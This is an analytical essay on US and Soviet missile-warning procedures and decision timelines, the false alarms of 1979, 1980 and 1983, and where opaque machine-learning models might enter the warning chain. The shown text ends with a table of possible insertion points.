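# Whether Officers and Leaders Can Question a Machine-Learning Missile Warning in the Minutes Before a Launch Decision

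## How a missile warning reaches a leader, and how many minutes each step takes

Missile warning means detecting a nuclear attack while the warheads are still in flight. A land-based intercontinental missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between Russia and the United States, and a missile from a submarine off the coast may take 10 to 15. The United States watches for both with infrared satellites and ground radars. Warning officers check the sensor reports and pass them up or reject them. Their commanders use the reports to make an attack assessment, a formal judgement of whether an attack is under way, with a stated level of confidence. That assessment goes to the president, the only person who can order the use of US nuclear weapons.

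How much time pressure the president then faces depends on whether the country wants to be able to launch on warning, which means retaliating on sensor evidence before any warhead has landed. The term in US documents for the US version is "launch under attack". The alternative is to ride out the attack and decide after warheads have landed. A country that intends to do this can take hours over a doubtful warning, but one that wants to keep launch on warning available has to settle whether the warning is real in a fraction of the flight time.

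Plans for this system now include artificial intelligence (AI). Saltini, Mishra and Reiner (2025) report in *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* that General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command (the headquarters that runs US nuclear forces), told the Senate in 2025 that AI was "central" to modernising the system, including for collecting and processing data. He added that the final decision on nuclear use would still rest on human judgement. How much that judgement can affect the decision depends first on how much time people have.

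### Why anyone would launch before impact

The case for launch on warning starts with missile silos. *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment* (Chambers, Warden and colleagues, 2019), a study Congress requested on ways to give the president more time, explains that submarines on patrol can hide and bombers can take off, but silos cannot move. The United States can detect missiles heading for its silos and launch its own before they arrive, and a president who chooses not to may lose the missiles in those silos.

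The idea of launch on warning, or firing missiles before an incoming attack lands, is about as old as the missiles. Jerome Wiesner, a White House science adviser, noted in 1959 that sensors able to detect a Soviet launch would give the United States time to fire from its threatened silos before they were hit, according to documents at the National Security Archive, a research institute that collects declassified papers. The first northern radar chain then gave commanders about fifteen minutes' notice. Launch on warning entered formal US war plans in the Carter and Reagan years, further documents from the National Security Archive (2019) show.

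Analysts disagree about how much this option still influences what would happen in an attack. Chambers and colleagues call the circumstances for using it remote, and note that successive administrations have made it policy not to rely on it and that a president "always has the option" to wait. Bruce Blair, a former Minuteman launch officer who became a disarmament specialist at Princeton, thought the policy would make little difference in an actual crisis. In *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority* (2018), he quotes General Lee Butler, a former head of the strategic forces, who said that the military never accepted riding out an attack at the operational level and built a process that "powerfully biased" the president towards launching. Blair called this "jamming" the president and wrote that exercises still featured it.

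These accounts are compatible. A president can let the deadline pass, but everyone below the president rehearses to meet it. Warning officers and commanders therefore get only as much time to raise doubts as launch on warning allows, whether or not a president would ever choose that option.

### From a hot plume to a report

An infrared satellite detects the heat of a missile's exhaust. *The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (Blair, 2019) puts the first detection at about one minute after launch. The satellite can follow the missile only while its engines burn, which is four to seven minutes, and then ground radars have to take over. According to *A Different Use for Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Weapons Command and Control* (Sankaran, 2019), forward radars pick the missile up independently once it rises over their horizon, and staff at the North American Aerospace Defense Command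 (NORAD), the joint US and Canadian warning command, weigh both sets of data against what they know of the political situation.

Strategic Command set out its procedures for these steps in instruction SI 534-16, dated September 2011, which a newer version may have replaced. The Nautilus Institute, a security research group, obtained a censored copy under the Freedom of Information Act. Its director, Hayes (2026), quotes long stretches of the instruction in *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16 "Missile Warning and NUDET Detection Operations"* ("NUDET" stands for nuclear detonation). Some of the hardware listed in the instruction has since changed, but it is still valuable as a public, official description of the steps, because the rest of the public literature relies heavily on retired officers and outside analysts.

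The instruction divides the work into three roles:

- **Detection** means picking out a real event, such as a missile launch, from a background of noise and known satellites. The noise includes the aurora, glare from the sun, and interference.
- **Discrimination** means working out, from the direction of flight, the location and similar features, whether the event threatens the United States or its interests.
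- **Notification** means sending the results to the command centres, by computer or by voice.

In each role, Strategic Command acknowledges a relationship between how well the system does the job and how often it produces an "anomalous report", meaning a report of something that is not what it seems to be. Operators can adjust this relationship, but they cannot eliminate the potential for such reports. In detection, for example, if engineers set the system to react to fainter heat sources, it will miss fewer launches but react to more sunlight, and the reverse happens if they set it to ignore faint sources. No setting eliminates both errors, so somebody has to decide in advance how many of each to tolerate.

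A notification should also give the command centre a fixed set of facts, the "who, what, when, and where" of the event. These don't include the reasons for believing the report, so a commander who wants to know those reasons has to ask.

According to Hayes, crews at Buckley, the Colorado base that runs the infrared satellites, typically see six to twenty missiles in an uneventful shift. Recent wars have involved hundreds in a single day. Warning officers therefore spend most of their time on launches that are real but harmless to the United States.

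### Strategic and theatre warning

Strategic Command sets different error limits for different users. For strategic warning, which here means warning of an attack that could call for a nuclear response, the instruction requires information that is "timely, accurate, continuous, unambiguous" and states that "there is little room for error". Theatre warning serves troops in a region such as Europe or the Middle East, who need to shelter from shorter-range missiles with short flight times. For them, Strategic Command describes a strategy of "assured" warning, which puts speed ahead of certainty and openly accepts more false reports, each of which sends some soldiers to a bunker for a few minutes.

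In peacetime, an operator in the theatre system must take two separate actions to release a missile report, such as pressing the release button twice, so that nobody sends one by accident. In a crisis, the site commander may require only one.

Hayes objects to the word "unambiguous", which recurs throughout the document. He argues that real-world information usually arrives degraded, and that a procedure that assumes otherwise is misleading, "if not delusional". The criticism goes a little far, since the same instruction concedes that anomalous reports will occur and provides for cancelling them. But he has found a real tension, because Strategic Command requires its strategic warning to be certain and admits in the same document that the sensors cannot provide certainty. Something else has to provide it, and has to rely on the same satellites and ground station that feed both kinds of warning.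 A fault in that equipment could affect both.

Dual phenomenology, the rule that two kinds of sensor using different physics must agree, helps close the gap. In practice, the two are an infrared satellite, which measures heat, and a radar, which measures an echo. Sunlight on a cloud can look like a rocket plume to a satellite but will produce no radar echo. Chambers and colleagues list the rule as the second of three checks on a false alarm. The first is the human analysts, who consider the data along with the international situation. The third is a conference of commanders and officials, who bring in other sources of information. They write that people identified every past false warning, including those of 1979 and 1980, before it reached the president for a decision.

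The rule depends on both kinds of sensor working and covering the area in question. Strategic Command rates each kind of sensor green if it covers at least 75 percent of a threat area, yellow if it covers from 25 percent to just under 75 percent, and red if it covers less than 25 percent. An officer who asks whether radar confirms the warning may first need to know whether a radar could have detected the missile.

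### Who speaks, and what a confidence statement is

A conference in this setting is a scripted call over secure lines, held at one of several levels. Hayes cites a 1985 Naval Postgraduate School thesis that counted frequent routine conferences about missile launches, fewer to evaluate possible threats, and only six that went on to a threat assessment conference. He notes that no comparable current figures are public.

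In a serious case, the first message up the chain is a statement of confidence. Four minutes after the launch, Blair writes, the warning teams at NORAD and Strategic Command must state whether they have no, medium or high confidence that North America faces a nuclear missile threat. Medium and high both lead to a call to the president, so a warning officer who leans slightly towards a real attack triggers the same call as one who is nearly sure. The statement is a human judgement, given without a percentage or reasons.

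NORAD's commander assesses attacks on North America. The commander of Strategic Command assesses attacks on US spacecraft, and takes over from any regional command that cannot do its own assessment. Blair, a specialist, has published differing accounts of who leads the president's briefing. In 2019 he wrote that NORAD's commander may describe the threat in some circumstances, but that Strategic Command always presents the nuclear options. Three months later, in *Loose cannons*, Blair (2020) wrote that a duty officer at the Pentagon gives the main briefing and Strategic Command adds details.

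The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and about ten other senior people, including the secretaries of defense and state, join the call if they reach a phone in time. They listen unless the president asks for their views. Blair reports that in exercises and real incidents over the decade before 2018, the alert often failed to reach key advisers in time, and that sometimes none of them joined, which left the president alone with the head of Strategic Command.

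Blair does not list the warning officers, who looked at the sensor reports, among the people on this call. If a president asks why the system shows missiles coming, the question goes to a commander, who is relying on what a warning officer reported a few minutes earlier. Sankaran cites the physicist Richard Garwin's complaint that this arrangement leaves the decision-maker "simply to endorse the claim of the sensors".

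### The ledger for a thirty-minute flight

Blair's timeline is for a Russian attack with land-based missiles. He had served in the launch force and talked to many senior generals, but the minutes are his own figures, not official ones. The left and middle columns below follow his timeline, and the right-hand column is calculated from his minutes.

| Minutes after launch | What happens | Most time anyone has for a question |
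|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | An infrared satellite registers the plume and sends the data to the warning centres | None |
| 1 to 4 | Warning officers check the data and state their confidence | 180 seconds, with the checking and reporting included |
| 4 to 9 | Commanders hear the report; if confidence is medium or high, staff reach the president and dial in advisers | 300 seconds, shared with the phone calls |
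| 9 to 10 | A commander briefs the president on the threat and the options | 60 seconds, mostly spent listening |
| 10 to 15 | Ground radars detect the missiles in mid-flight; warning officers confirm the attack | Overlaps with the president's deliberation |
| 10 to 17 | The president hears updates, may consult, and decides | 420 seconds |
| 17 to 20 | The president proves his or her identity with a code; the Pentagon sends the order | None |
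| 20 to 22 | Launch crews check the order and unlock the missiles | None |
| 22 to 27 | Silo-based missiles fire over five minutes | None |
| 27 to 30 | The first incoming warheads explode | None |

The warning centre has at most 180 seconds. In *Prove It Before You Use It*, Falcone, Rodriguez Cefalu and colleagues (2023) give a warning officer less than two minutes to evaluate and report an alert. They label the scenario fictitious but say they built it from open sources. If the figure is right, the officer has time to compare the alert with the sensor's settings and raw output, and perhaps to ask a colleague one question.

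At the command, staff have five minutes to brief two commanders, find the president, and connect a dozen people in different places. Any question a commander sends back to the watch floor takes time from these tasks.

The order of the steps matters at least as much as their length. In Blair's timeline, the staff call the president and the commander gives the briefing before the radars have reported, so at minute ten the president's information about an attack comes from only one kind of sensor. But Chambers and colleagues write that a signal must meet the test of dual phenomenology, meaning confirmation by two kinds of sensor that rely on different physics, before it counts as a viable threat. Probably both are right, and the rule applies to the final assessment, not the first phone call. In that case, the radar evidence arrives between minute ten and minute fifteen, while the president is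 already deliberating. If it arrives at minute fifteen, the president has two minutes left to weigh a warning that has passed the test.

Two minutes is close to what others have found. Jeffrey Lewis, a nonproliferation researcher at the James Martin Center, made a timeline of his own, and Lewis, in *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?*, concludes that detecting an attack, ruling out a false alarm and leaving time to launch would give the president "at best 2-3 minutes" to weigh the options. An earlier version of the timeline allowed four, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Counting down to midnight with the president* (2016). The other published figures are higher:

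- Six minutes or less in some high-threat situations, after a briefing of as little as 30 seconds (Blair in 2018).
- Under seven minutes once staff have confirmed the attack and notified the president, in Responsible Statecraft (2021).
- Seven minutes, from the ledger above.
- At most ten minutes, by Blair's estimate in The Japan Times (2017).
- At most twelve minutes, a figure that Brown and Lewis, in *Reframing the Nuclear De-alerting Debate*, take from a 2012 commission of the disarmament group Global Zero.

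Published estimates range from two minutes to twelve. Most of the spread seems to come from where each author starts and stops counting. Some start when the phone rings and others when the briefing ends. The stopping point depends on how long the missiles need to get away, and estimates of that also differ. Brown and Lewis give two minutes for the launch process of silo-based missiles, while Falcone and colleagues cite a minimum launch sequence of five. Blair wrote in 2018 that as many as 400 missiles could leave their silos less than five minutes after the president's order, but his 2019 ledger gives ten minutes from the decision to the last launch. A 1975 study for the Air Force by the RAND research institute, held at the National Security Archive, estimated about seven minutes from the decision until the missiles reached high altitude.

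If launch crews need only five minutes, the president in Blair's timeline could decide at minute 22 rather than minute 17, and would have twelve minutes after the briefing rather than seven. Twelve minutes is the top of the published range. Lewis's figure, at the bottom, seems to be the time left if the president waits for radar confirmation and the crews need their full ten minutes. Outsiders cannot tell which figure is closer to the truth, so it would be unwise to plan a check on a warning that works only if the president has twelve minutes.

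### The ledger for a submarine-launched missile

A missile launched from a submarine has a shorter flight, but the procedures are the same. Blair's detailed timeline assumes only land-based missiles. For submarine-launched missiles, he gives a flight time of 10 to 15 minutes and says the decision process would shrink further. Sankaran puts the shortest flight at eight minutes. Blair thought cruise missiles fired from coastal waters might arrive with no warning.

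The table below is calculated from the figures above. The first column of figures uses the time each step takes in the thirty-minute timeline, and the second uses the fastest time any source above gives for that step.

| Step | Minutes at the usual pace | Minutes at the fastest published pace |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite registers the launch | 1 | 1 |
| Warning officers check and report | 3 | 2 (Falcone and colleagues, fictitious scenario) |
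| Staff reach the president and advisers | 5 | 5 |
| Commander briefs the president | 1 | 0.5 (Blair in 2018) |
| Decision to last silo-based launch | 10 | 5 (Blair in 2018) |
| Total before anyone deliberates | 20 | 13.5 |
| Left over from a 15-minute flight | 5 too few | 1.5 |
| Left over from a 10-minute flight | 10 too few | 3.5 too few |

At the usual pace, the procedure takes longer than a submarine missile's flight. At the fastest pace, it leaves the president 90 seconds in the longer flight and no time in the shorter one. The table is crude, since some steps could overlap, and a missile that reaches Washington in ten minutes may not be the one that threatens a silo in Montana. In the shorter flight, the threat to the president, rather than to the silos, may set the deadline. Chambers and colleagues regard an attack aimed at the national leadership as the most worrying threat in terms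 of decision time. The Carnegie Endowment (2019) adds that if the president dies before acting, it will be very hard to get a usable decision from a successor. A president who believes that may feel pressure to decide before the missile arrives, whatever happens to the silos.

The step that could be shortened most is the five minutes spent reaching people. Blair notes that the head of Strategic Command might skip the formal conference and telephone the president directly, even on a mobile phone. This would save minutes but leave out the advisers, who might have asked questions.

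The other way to save time is to alert the leader before anyone is sure what a launch is. Blair wrote in 2018 that even the close calls of the Cold War never reached the president, but that in the following decades there were more launches to track and they were harder to interpret, and staff several times notified presidents of an ambiguous threat while it was still developing. Early notice gives the leader more time to deliberate, but the evidence is weaker and more of the warnings turn out to be nothing.

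### Other nuclear-armed states

Brown and Lewis put the flight time of US land-based missiles to Russian territory at less than 30 minutes, about the same as in the other direction. A Russian warning has reached the country's leader at least once, in January 1995, when warning crews reportedly mistook a Norwegian and American research rocket for a missile and aides brought the nuclear command case to President Boris Yeltsin. The Soviet Union's Perimeter system, in service from 1985, could broadcast the launch order from rockets based in hardened silos after an attack had landed, so retaliation did not depend entirely on a decision in the first few minutes.

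Public information about China, India and Pakistan is much better on who decides than on how quickly they do so. Saltini and colleagues describe China's command system as simpler than the American or Russian one and free of Cold War hardware, which lets China install modern technology quickly. India's two-tier authority consists of a Political Council under the prime minister and an Executive Council that supports it. Pakistan has a National Command Authority, also under the prime minister, and a Strategic Plans Division that runs nuclear matters. Both countries keep their command hubs close to the political centre, and Saltini and colleagues warn that one failure could disable the whole structure.

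None of this gives the minutes for each step in these countries, so any such figures are guesses. India and Pakistan share a border, so a missile between them could arrive in less time than the shortest flights in the American figures. A council that has to meet would find it hard to do so before impact, which makes a decision on warning alone look close to impossible.

### Learned models and opacity

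In all these timelines, a person examines a sensor report and decides whether to believe it. A learned model, which is software whose behaviour comes from fitting it to data, could do part of the examination. In ordinary software, a programmer writes the rules, such as flagging a launch if a heat source is bright enough and lasts long enough. To make a learned model, developers collect many examples, such as infrared recordings labelled to show which ones were launches. A training procedure then adjusts a large set of numbers inside the program until its outputs match the labels. The finished model may sort new recordings very well, but nobody wrote its rule down, and an engineer who opens the file will find the numbers without an explanation of them.

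A system is opaque when the person who must act on its output cannot find out why the system produced it. Opacity has three causes, which need different remedies.

Secrecy can keep the reason for a warning from the person making the decision, even when someone else knows it or could find it. The released copy of SI 534-16 is an example of secrecy in a document, because censors removed the ten measures Strategic Command uses to judge its warning performance. Inside the government, a security clearance or a different distribution list can fix this.

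Users may also lack the training to follow the reason for a warning, even when it is available. Carnegie Endowment analysts expect that any president will probably lack a deep understanding of the warning and command system. Chambers and colleagues found that most of the people likely to advise on a nuclear decision have had minimal exposure to the process, and that its language and procedures may confuse even experienced policy makers. Briefings and exercises can fix this if senior officials make time for them.

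The last cause is the complexity of the model itself. Even an engineer who helped build the system, with full clearance and unlimited time, may be unable to say why it classified one recording as a launch and another as sunlight, because the reason does not exist anywhere in a form that a person can read.

In a fictional scenario by Falcone and colleagues, a warning officer, a sergeant at Buckley, used to check each alert against the sensor's settings and its raw data. A modernised system with machine-learning tools has made the raw data inaccessible to him, and he wonders whether the algorithm learned from flawed data. The scenario shows how easily two causes mix. His worry about the algorithm comes from the model's complexity, but the raw data are missing because of how someone chose to build the console, and access to them could be restored.

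Older warning software was already opaque to a president because of secrecy and lack of training. A warning officer has the clearance and the training, and could in principle trace an alert from rule-based software back to the rule that triggered it. The complexity of machine-learning software is therefore a new obstacle mainly for officers on the watch floor, who are best able to question an alert but have three minutes at most to do it.

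## How officers caught false warnings from older computers

In 1979, 1980 and 1983, warning screens showed officers a nuclear attack that was not happening, and the officers decided not to believe them. These alarms show how people check a warning when they have only minutes. The evidence is uneven. The US government has declassified memos on the two American alarms, some written within days, though mostly by officials with an interest in showing that the system had worked. For the Soviet alarm of 1983, historians rely largely on interviews that Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, gave years later.

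### November 1979: a simulated attack on the live screens

On the morning of 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD's command post in Colorado showed a mass missile attack on the United States. The same attack appeared at Strategic Air Command (SAC), which then ran the country's bombers and land-based missiles, at the Pentagon's command center, and at the Pentagon's backup site in Maryland. The National Security Archive puts the total at 1,400 missiles. Defense Secretary Harold Brown wrote to President Jimmy Carter of more than 200 missiles launched from submarines. His memo is attached to Odom's *NORAD False Alarm* (1979), a covering note by a White House military aide.

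NORAD was testing software on its new computers with a simulated Soviet attack, and the test data crossed into the live warning display. Newspapers reported that someone had loaded the wrong training tape, and the story persists, but the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a collection of declassified papers with commentary, calls this a distortion.

Because the scenario was realistic, officers could see little sign that the warning was false. Wright (2015), in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, writes that the signs of an all-out attack on command centers, bombers and missile silos were unmistakable. He adds that relations with Moscow were fairly calm at the time, which gave the officers some reason for doubt, but they needed firmer evidence.

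According to Forden's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age*, the officers reviewed the raw data from the infrared satellites, before NORAD's computers had processed it, and checked with the early-warning radars. Neither showed an attack. Brown's memo adds that the satellites, their communication links and the radars were all working normally. This matters because a broken sensor also shows nothing, so an officer has to know that the equipment is running before taking an empty screen as evidence that there is no attack.

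Accounts differ on how long officers took to recognize the warning of November 9, 1979, as false. Brown told Carter that officials at SAC and the Pentagon noticed inconsistencies within 60 seconds, that NORAD's staff did so in about a minute, and that a conference call judged the warning false in less than six minutes. The Air Force Historical Foundation's short note *November 9, 1979* gives eight minutes between the appearance of the test data and NORAD's assessment that no strategic attack was under way. Both figures could be right if the officers on the call decided before NORAD issued its formal statement. Brown also had a reason to prefer the shorter figure, since he was arguing to Carter that the episode was reassuring.

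On Blair's timeline for a real attack, doubts raised at minute one would come in time to affect the warning officers' confidence statement at minute four. A firm answer at minute six or eight would arrive while staff were already phoning the president. If submarine-launched missiles took only eight minutes, the shortest flight time Sankaran gives, the first would have been landing as NORAD finished its assessment.

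In 1979 the officers never called the top-level conference that brings in the president, because their early doubts made it seem unnecessary. Ten fighters took off, as did the president's airborne command post, without the president. Brown wrote that no nuclear-armed aircraft were activated and that nobody ordered a higher alert for any nuclear forces. But Wright says that bomber crews went to their planes and missile crews went on heightened alert, and Forden says that the missile launch centers received a preliminary warning. Brown's account is the closest to the event, and the report about bomber crews may have been confused with June 1980, when SAC certainly did send them to their aircraft.

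NORAD then spent four months looking for the cause. Hartinger (1980), the command's new head, reported to the Air Force that investigators could not reproduce the precise failure or say whether a person, a computer or both had been at fault. The officers on duty had correctly rejected the warning within minutes without knowing why the computer had produced it, because they had separate evidence about whether missiles were in the air.

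### June 1980: command posts that disagreed

At 2:26 a.m. Washington time on 3 June 1980, SAC's display showed two submarine-launched missiles heading for the United States. Eighteen seconds later it showed more, and the count soon reached 200. Senators Hart and Goldwater (1980) report in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, written for the Armed Services Committee, that SAC's officers first phoned NORAD, whose staff had no sign of any launch. Even so, in less than two minutes SAC sent its bomber crews to start their engines, because its practice was to protect the bombers even when officers doubted the data.

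The alarm followed a similar one on 28 May and recurred on 6 June. The table gives the counts from the U.S. Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), a second memo from Brown to Carter. Two counts missing from that memo, for the Pentagon in May and for Maryland on 3 June, come from a talking paper written that summer, Budura's *3/6 June False Indications* (1980).

| Date | SAC, Nebraska | Pentagon | Backup site, Maryland | NORAD |
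|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 May | 2,020, for six seconds | Nothing | 9,000, about as briefly | Nothing |
| 3 June | 2, then 200, then 2,020 | 200, then 220 shown as already landed | Nothing | Nothing |
| 6 June | 2,000 | 6 | 2,020 | Nothing |

On 3 June the Pentagon's screen began showing missiles twelve minutes after Strategic Air Command's did, and then showed 220 warheads as having hit their targets. Hart and Goldwater report that every command post concluded within minutes that the data were wrong, for three reasons: the sensors had detected nothing, the display did not follow any sequence that a real launch would, and the posts were seeing different things.

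The officers could make these comparisons because the satellites and the coastal radars that watched for submarine missiles sent their data straight to all four command posts. NORAD analysed the same data and sent out its own version, so a duty officer had two displays of the same supposed attack. The false missiles appeared only on the display fed by NORAD. But the northern radars, which watched for land-based missiles, sent their data only to NORAD. When SAC's screen showed 2,020 missiles attributed to those radars, its officers had no direct radar feed to compare and had to rely on the telephone and the satellites, which showed no launches.

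Investigators traced the fault to a machine that turned NORAD's results into messages for the other posts. To show that the lines were open, NORAD constantly sent a message in the same format as a real attack report, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. A failing 46-cent chip replaced some of the zeros with 2s. NORAD's own screen took its data by another route, so its staff never saw the false figures, and they had no display of what their computer was sending out. This explanation is probably right, but the 9,000 and the 6 in Brown's counts don't fit a fault that only wrote 2s, and Brown later told Carter that NORAD could not reproduce the failure when it tested the suspect circuit.

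Officers rejected the data in a few minutes, but standing down took far longer. On 3 June the conference call ended 32 minutes after the first false display, and SAC's alert ended a minute later. On 6 June NORAD immediately said it had no confidence in the displays, but SAC's alert still lasted 17 minutes. Some of the delay came from the procedures. According to Hart and Goldwater, the Pentagon's duty officer called a higher-level conference on 3 June to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. That step automatically started takeoff preparations for the Pacific Command's airborne command post, and the plane took off after NORAD had confirmed that nothing was wrong.

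The senators noticed an "air of confusion" after the officers had rejected the data, and asked whether the officers could have dealt with a real attack that arrived behind a burst of bad data. Brown worried that repeated false alarms would teach officers to ignore a true one. These events don't settle either concern, because they tested only whether the officers would reject a false warning.

A well-known White House story may also be about this alarm. Robert Gates, later defense secretary, wrote in his memoirs that Odom woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, the national security adviser, at three in the morning to report 250 Soviet missiles, then phoned again to say there were 2,200. A minute before Brzezinski meant to call the president, Odom phoned a third time to say that other warning systems showed no launches. The National Security Archive dated the calls to November 1979 in its 2012 collection,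 whereas Kimball (2019), of the Arms Control Association, puts them on 3 June 1980. June fits better, because the 1979 alarm began shortly before nine in the morning and 2,200 is the kind of number the chip would produce. If the story is accurate, Brzezinski heard the missile count well before he heard that officers doubted it.

### Confidence in the system and confidence in an attack

NORAD gave separate statements of "system confidence" and of its own confidence that there was a threat. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *NORAD False Events* (1980) covers two smaller errors from that March. In one, the computer at a radar site still under test treated a simulated target as real. In the other, an operator in Australia put a switch in the wrong position during a satellite test, so test data went out as real. Both times, NORAD called a conference and gave it both statements.

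The memo does not define system confidence, but officers' use of the term suggests that it refers to whether the equipment is delivering valid data. NORAD's own assessment concerns whether North America is under attack. GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by Congress's auditors, likewise lists confidence assessments as something NORAD supplied in addition to its warning messages.

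A sensor can detect a real object when no attack is under way, as happened on 3 October 1979. Odom's *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning* (1979), a memo to Brzezinski from that day, reports that one of three West Coast radars indicated "with high confidence" that a submarine missile would land 150 nautical miles off Oregon. Hart and Goldwater identify the object as a rocket body about to fall out of orbit. In June 1980 the sensors were working, but the machine that passed on their results was faulty. A single confidence figure would not have shown an officer which of these problems had occurred, and an officer needs to know that to decide whom to phone.

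After the June alarms, according to Budura, a new rule kept SAC from raising its readiness until NORAD reported medium or high system confidence, or until SAC received satellite or coastal radar data directly. Before that, any sign of attack on the screen had been enough to start the bombers' engines. Blair's account of the present-day procedure covers only the statement about the attack, so outsiders can't easily tell how much the statement about system confidence still matters.

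### September 1983: five launches at the highest reliability

Soviet radars could detect warheads only once they rose above the horizon, which might leave the country's leaders 15 minutes of warning. To gain about 15 more, the Soviet Union had just begun using a set of satellites called Oko ("eye"), which watched the American missile fields for launches. Petrov commanded the bunker south of Moscow where officers checked the satellites' warnings before passing them on.

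Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a siren went off and a red screen showed the word "launch". Petrov described the next minutes in the BBC's *Stanislav Petrov* (2013). The computer rated the alert's reliability as "highest". A second launch appeared a minute later, then a third, fourth and fifth, and the display changed from "launch" to "missile strike". His instructions were to report a strike to the military leadership. No rule limited how long he could think, but he knew that every second he took left the leaders less time.

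Petrov found little to check the computer readout against. Chatham House, a London research institute that has reconstructed the night mainly from interviews with him, writes that he checked the readings from other Oko satellites and they matched the warning. He also tried to get visual confirmation, but accounts of that attempt conflict. Chatham House says bad weather made a visual check impossible. According to the BBC, a group of "satellite radar operators" told him they had registered no missiles, but they were only a support service, and the protocol required him to decide from the computer readout.

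The observers' report that they saw nothing gave Petrov good evidence against an attack if they had a clear view, but no evidence either way if cloud or darkness blocked it. The ground radars had a similar problem, because they could not have seen a missile from Montana until it was about halfway to its target. Chatham House counts the lack of radar or telescope data among Petrov's reasons for doubt, but that data would also have been missing minutes after a real launch.

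That left him with the warning itself and what he knew about the machine. He believed the United States would open a war with a massive strike, so five missiles from a single base made no sense to him as a first blow. The alert's top reliability score also made him suspicious. A target had to pass 28 or 29 checks before the computer confirmed it, and he doubted that it could have passed them all under those conditions. He had spent several weeks debugging the main computer, according to Chatham House, and the Oko satellites already had a record of failures.

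Petrov phoned the duty officer at army headquarters and reported a malfunction. Some writers say that he "took no action" or refused to pass the alert up. Others, including Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000) in *False alarm, nuclear danger*, think the computer may have sent the warnings to the General Staff automatically. These accounts differ less than they seem to, because if the General Staff already had the alert, Petrov still had to say whether it was true.

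No published account gives a reliable figure for how long Petrov took to decide. He put the odds that the warning was real at 50-50, and had no confirmation that it was false until 23 minutes later, when he realised that no warheads had landed. The Americans in 1979 and 1980 had rejected their warnings after confirming that the sensors had detected nothing, whereas Petrov relied on his judgement of what an attack would look like.

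Forden and colleagues later gave their best guess at what had happened. The satellite on watch, Cosmos 1382, was near the highest point of its orbit, almost 32,000 kilometres up. It viewed the American missile fields at a grazing angle, through a great deal of air, because the designers expected the atmosphere to absorb stray sunlight. That night the satellite, the missile field at Malmstrom in Montana and the sun lined up. High clouds over Malmstrom, above most of the absorbing air, could then reflect concentrated sunlight into the infrared sensor, which would register it as the glow of rocket exhaust. The computer counted another launch each time a new cloud caught the light.

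This explanation is hard to reconcile with the report that other satellites confirmed the warning, because the reflection depends on one satellite's exact position. Either that recollection is faulty or the other satellites' readings were less independent than they seemed.

The following year, the Soviet Union apparently began keeping a warning satellite in a fixed position over the eastern Atlantic, where it viewed the same missile fields from a very different angle. A cloud that reflects sunlight into one satellite will not reflect it into the other. The second angle addressed this fault well, but it guarded against fewer errors than dual phenomenology, because two infrared satellites can still share faulty software.

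### What the checks drew on

None of these systems was a learned model, yet Petrov could not find out during his shift why the computer was so sure, and NORAD's staff could not see the messages their own machine was sending. Opacity is older than machine learning. What the officers had was a set of resources for judging a warning without knowing the reason for it:

- Raw data that reached them by a separate route. The direct satellite and radar feeds exposed the error in 1980 because they bypassed the faulty machine. Had the engineers sent everything through NORAD to save money or simplify the screens, all the displays could have been wrong together.

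- A second sensor that was working and in a position to see the missiles. The Americans had this in 1979. Petrov had satellites of the same design and perhaps some observers with a blocked view.

- An idea of what a real attack looks like. In June 1978 a false warning came from a radar that sits near the end of the warning sequence, and Odom (1978), in *Daily Report Item*, noted that this made an attack very unlikely from the start, since earlier sensors should have reported first. The call ended after seven minutes. This resource is the easiest to defeat. The 1979 simulation looked right, and Forden points out that if the sunlight had produced hundreds of launches instead of five, the Soviet Union might have fired its missiles.

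- Knowledge of how the system fails. Petrov had it from debugging the computer. It covers mainly the failures that have already happened, and a new one can always turn up. In 1960 a radar in Greenland picked up echoes from the Moon and generated a report of a missile attack. Even a known fault may not be enough, as SAC showed when it sent its crews to their bombers again on 6 June 1980, three days after the first alarm.

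- Freedom to disobey the readout. American officers had a conference call in which NORAD could overrule the screens. The Soviet protocol gave Petrov no such backing, and he believed that a colleague trained only as a soldier would have reported the attack. His superiors reprimanded him a few days later, officially for mistakes in the logbook.

These episodes reassured Brown, who told Carter that the country could rely on its "human safeguards". Scott Sagan, a Stanford political scientist whose criticism the National Security Archive summarises, thought this too optimistic. If the Soviet Union had been testing missiles at the time, or the two countries had been in a crisis, the raw data and the second sensor might have shown something, and the officers would have had to decide how much of it to believe.

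## Where a learned model enters the warning chain and what it hides

Officers caught the false warnings of 1979, 1980 and 1983 by checking the computer's output against raw data, a second sensor, or what they knew about how a war would begin. A learned model could take over any of several steps between the sensor and the leader, and how many of these checks officers keep will depend on which step it takes over.

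Hays (2026), in *On the Precipice*, a study of nuclear command for the Federation of American Scientists, notes that by the 1970s American infrared satellites already used automated recognition to separate missile plumes from background heat. (Hays is a former Pentagon space adviser, not the Hayes who analysed Strategic Command's instruction.) Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*, describe today's early-warning software as rule-based programs that identify a launch and its trajectory, then pass the result to people for validation. They add that planners of nuclear systems have historically preferred software whose reasoning people can follow and verify.

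Governments have published little about where learned models would enter the warning chain. The five positions below come from tasks that officials, contractors and analysts describe, and the last two columns are inferences from how each task works.

| Position | What goes in | What comes out | What a warning officer could still inspect | Older checks that survive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rejecting clutter | Infrared images from a satellite | A list of heat sources that look like launches | The images, if the console shows them | Radar; the expected pattern of an attack |
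| Typing a missile | Plume brightness, acceleration and heading | A missile type, perhaps with a score | Launch site, heading, burn time | The radar's calculation of where the missile will land |
| Fusing satellite and radar | Data from both sensors | One track or one score | The two separate reports, only if engineers keep them | The expected pattern of an attack; radar confirmation only through a separate feed |
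| Inferring intent | Troop movements, communications, imagery, intelligence reports | An estimate of what an adversary is about to do | Single indicators, given hours to look | Both sensors |
| Summarising in words | The outputs above, plus intelligence | A few sentences for a commander | The displays behind the text | All of them for an officer at the displays; none for someone who only hears the text |

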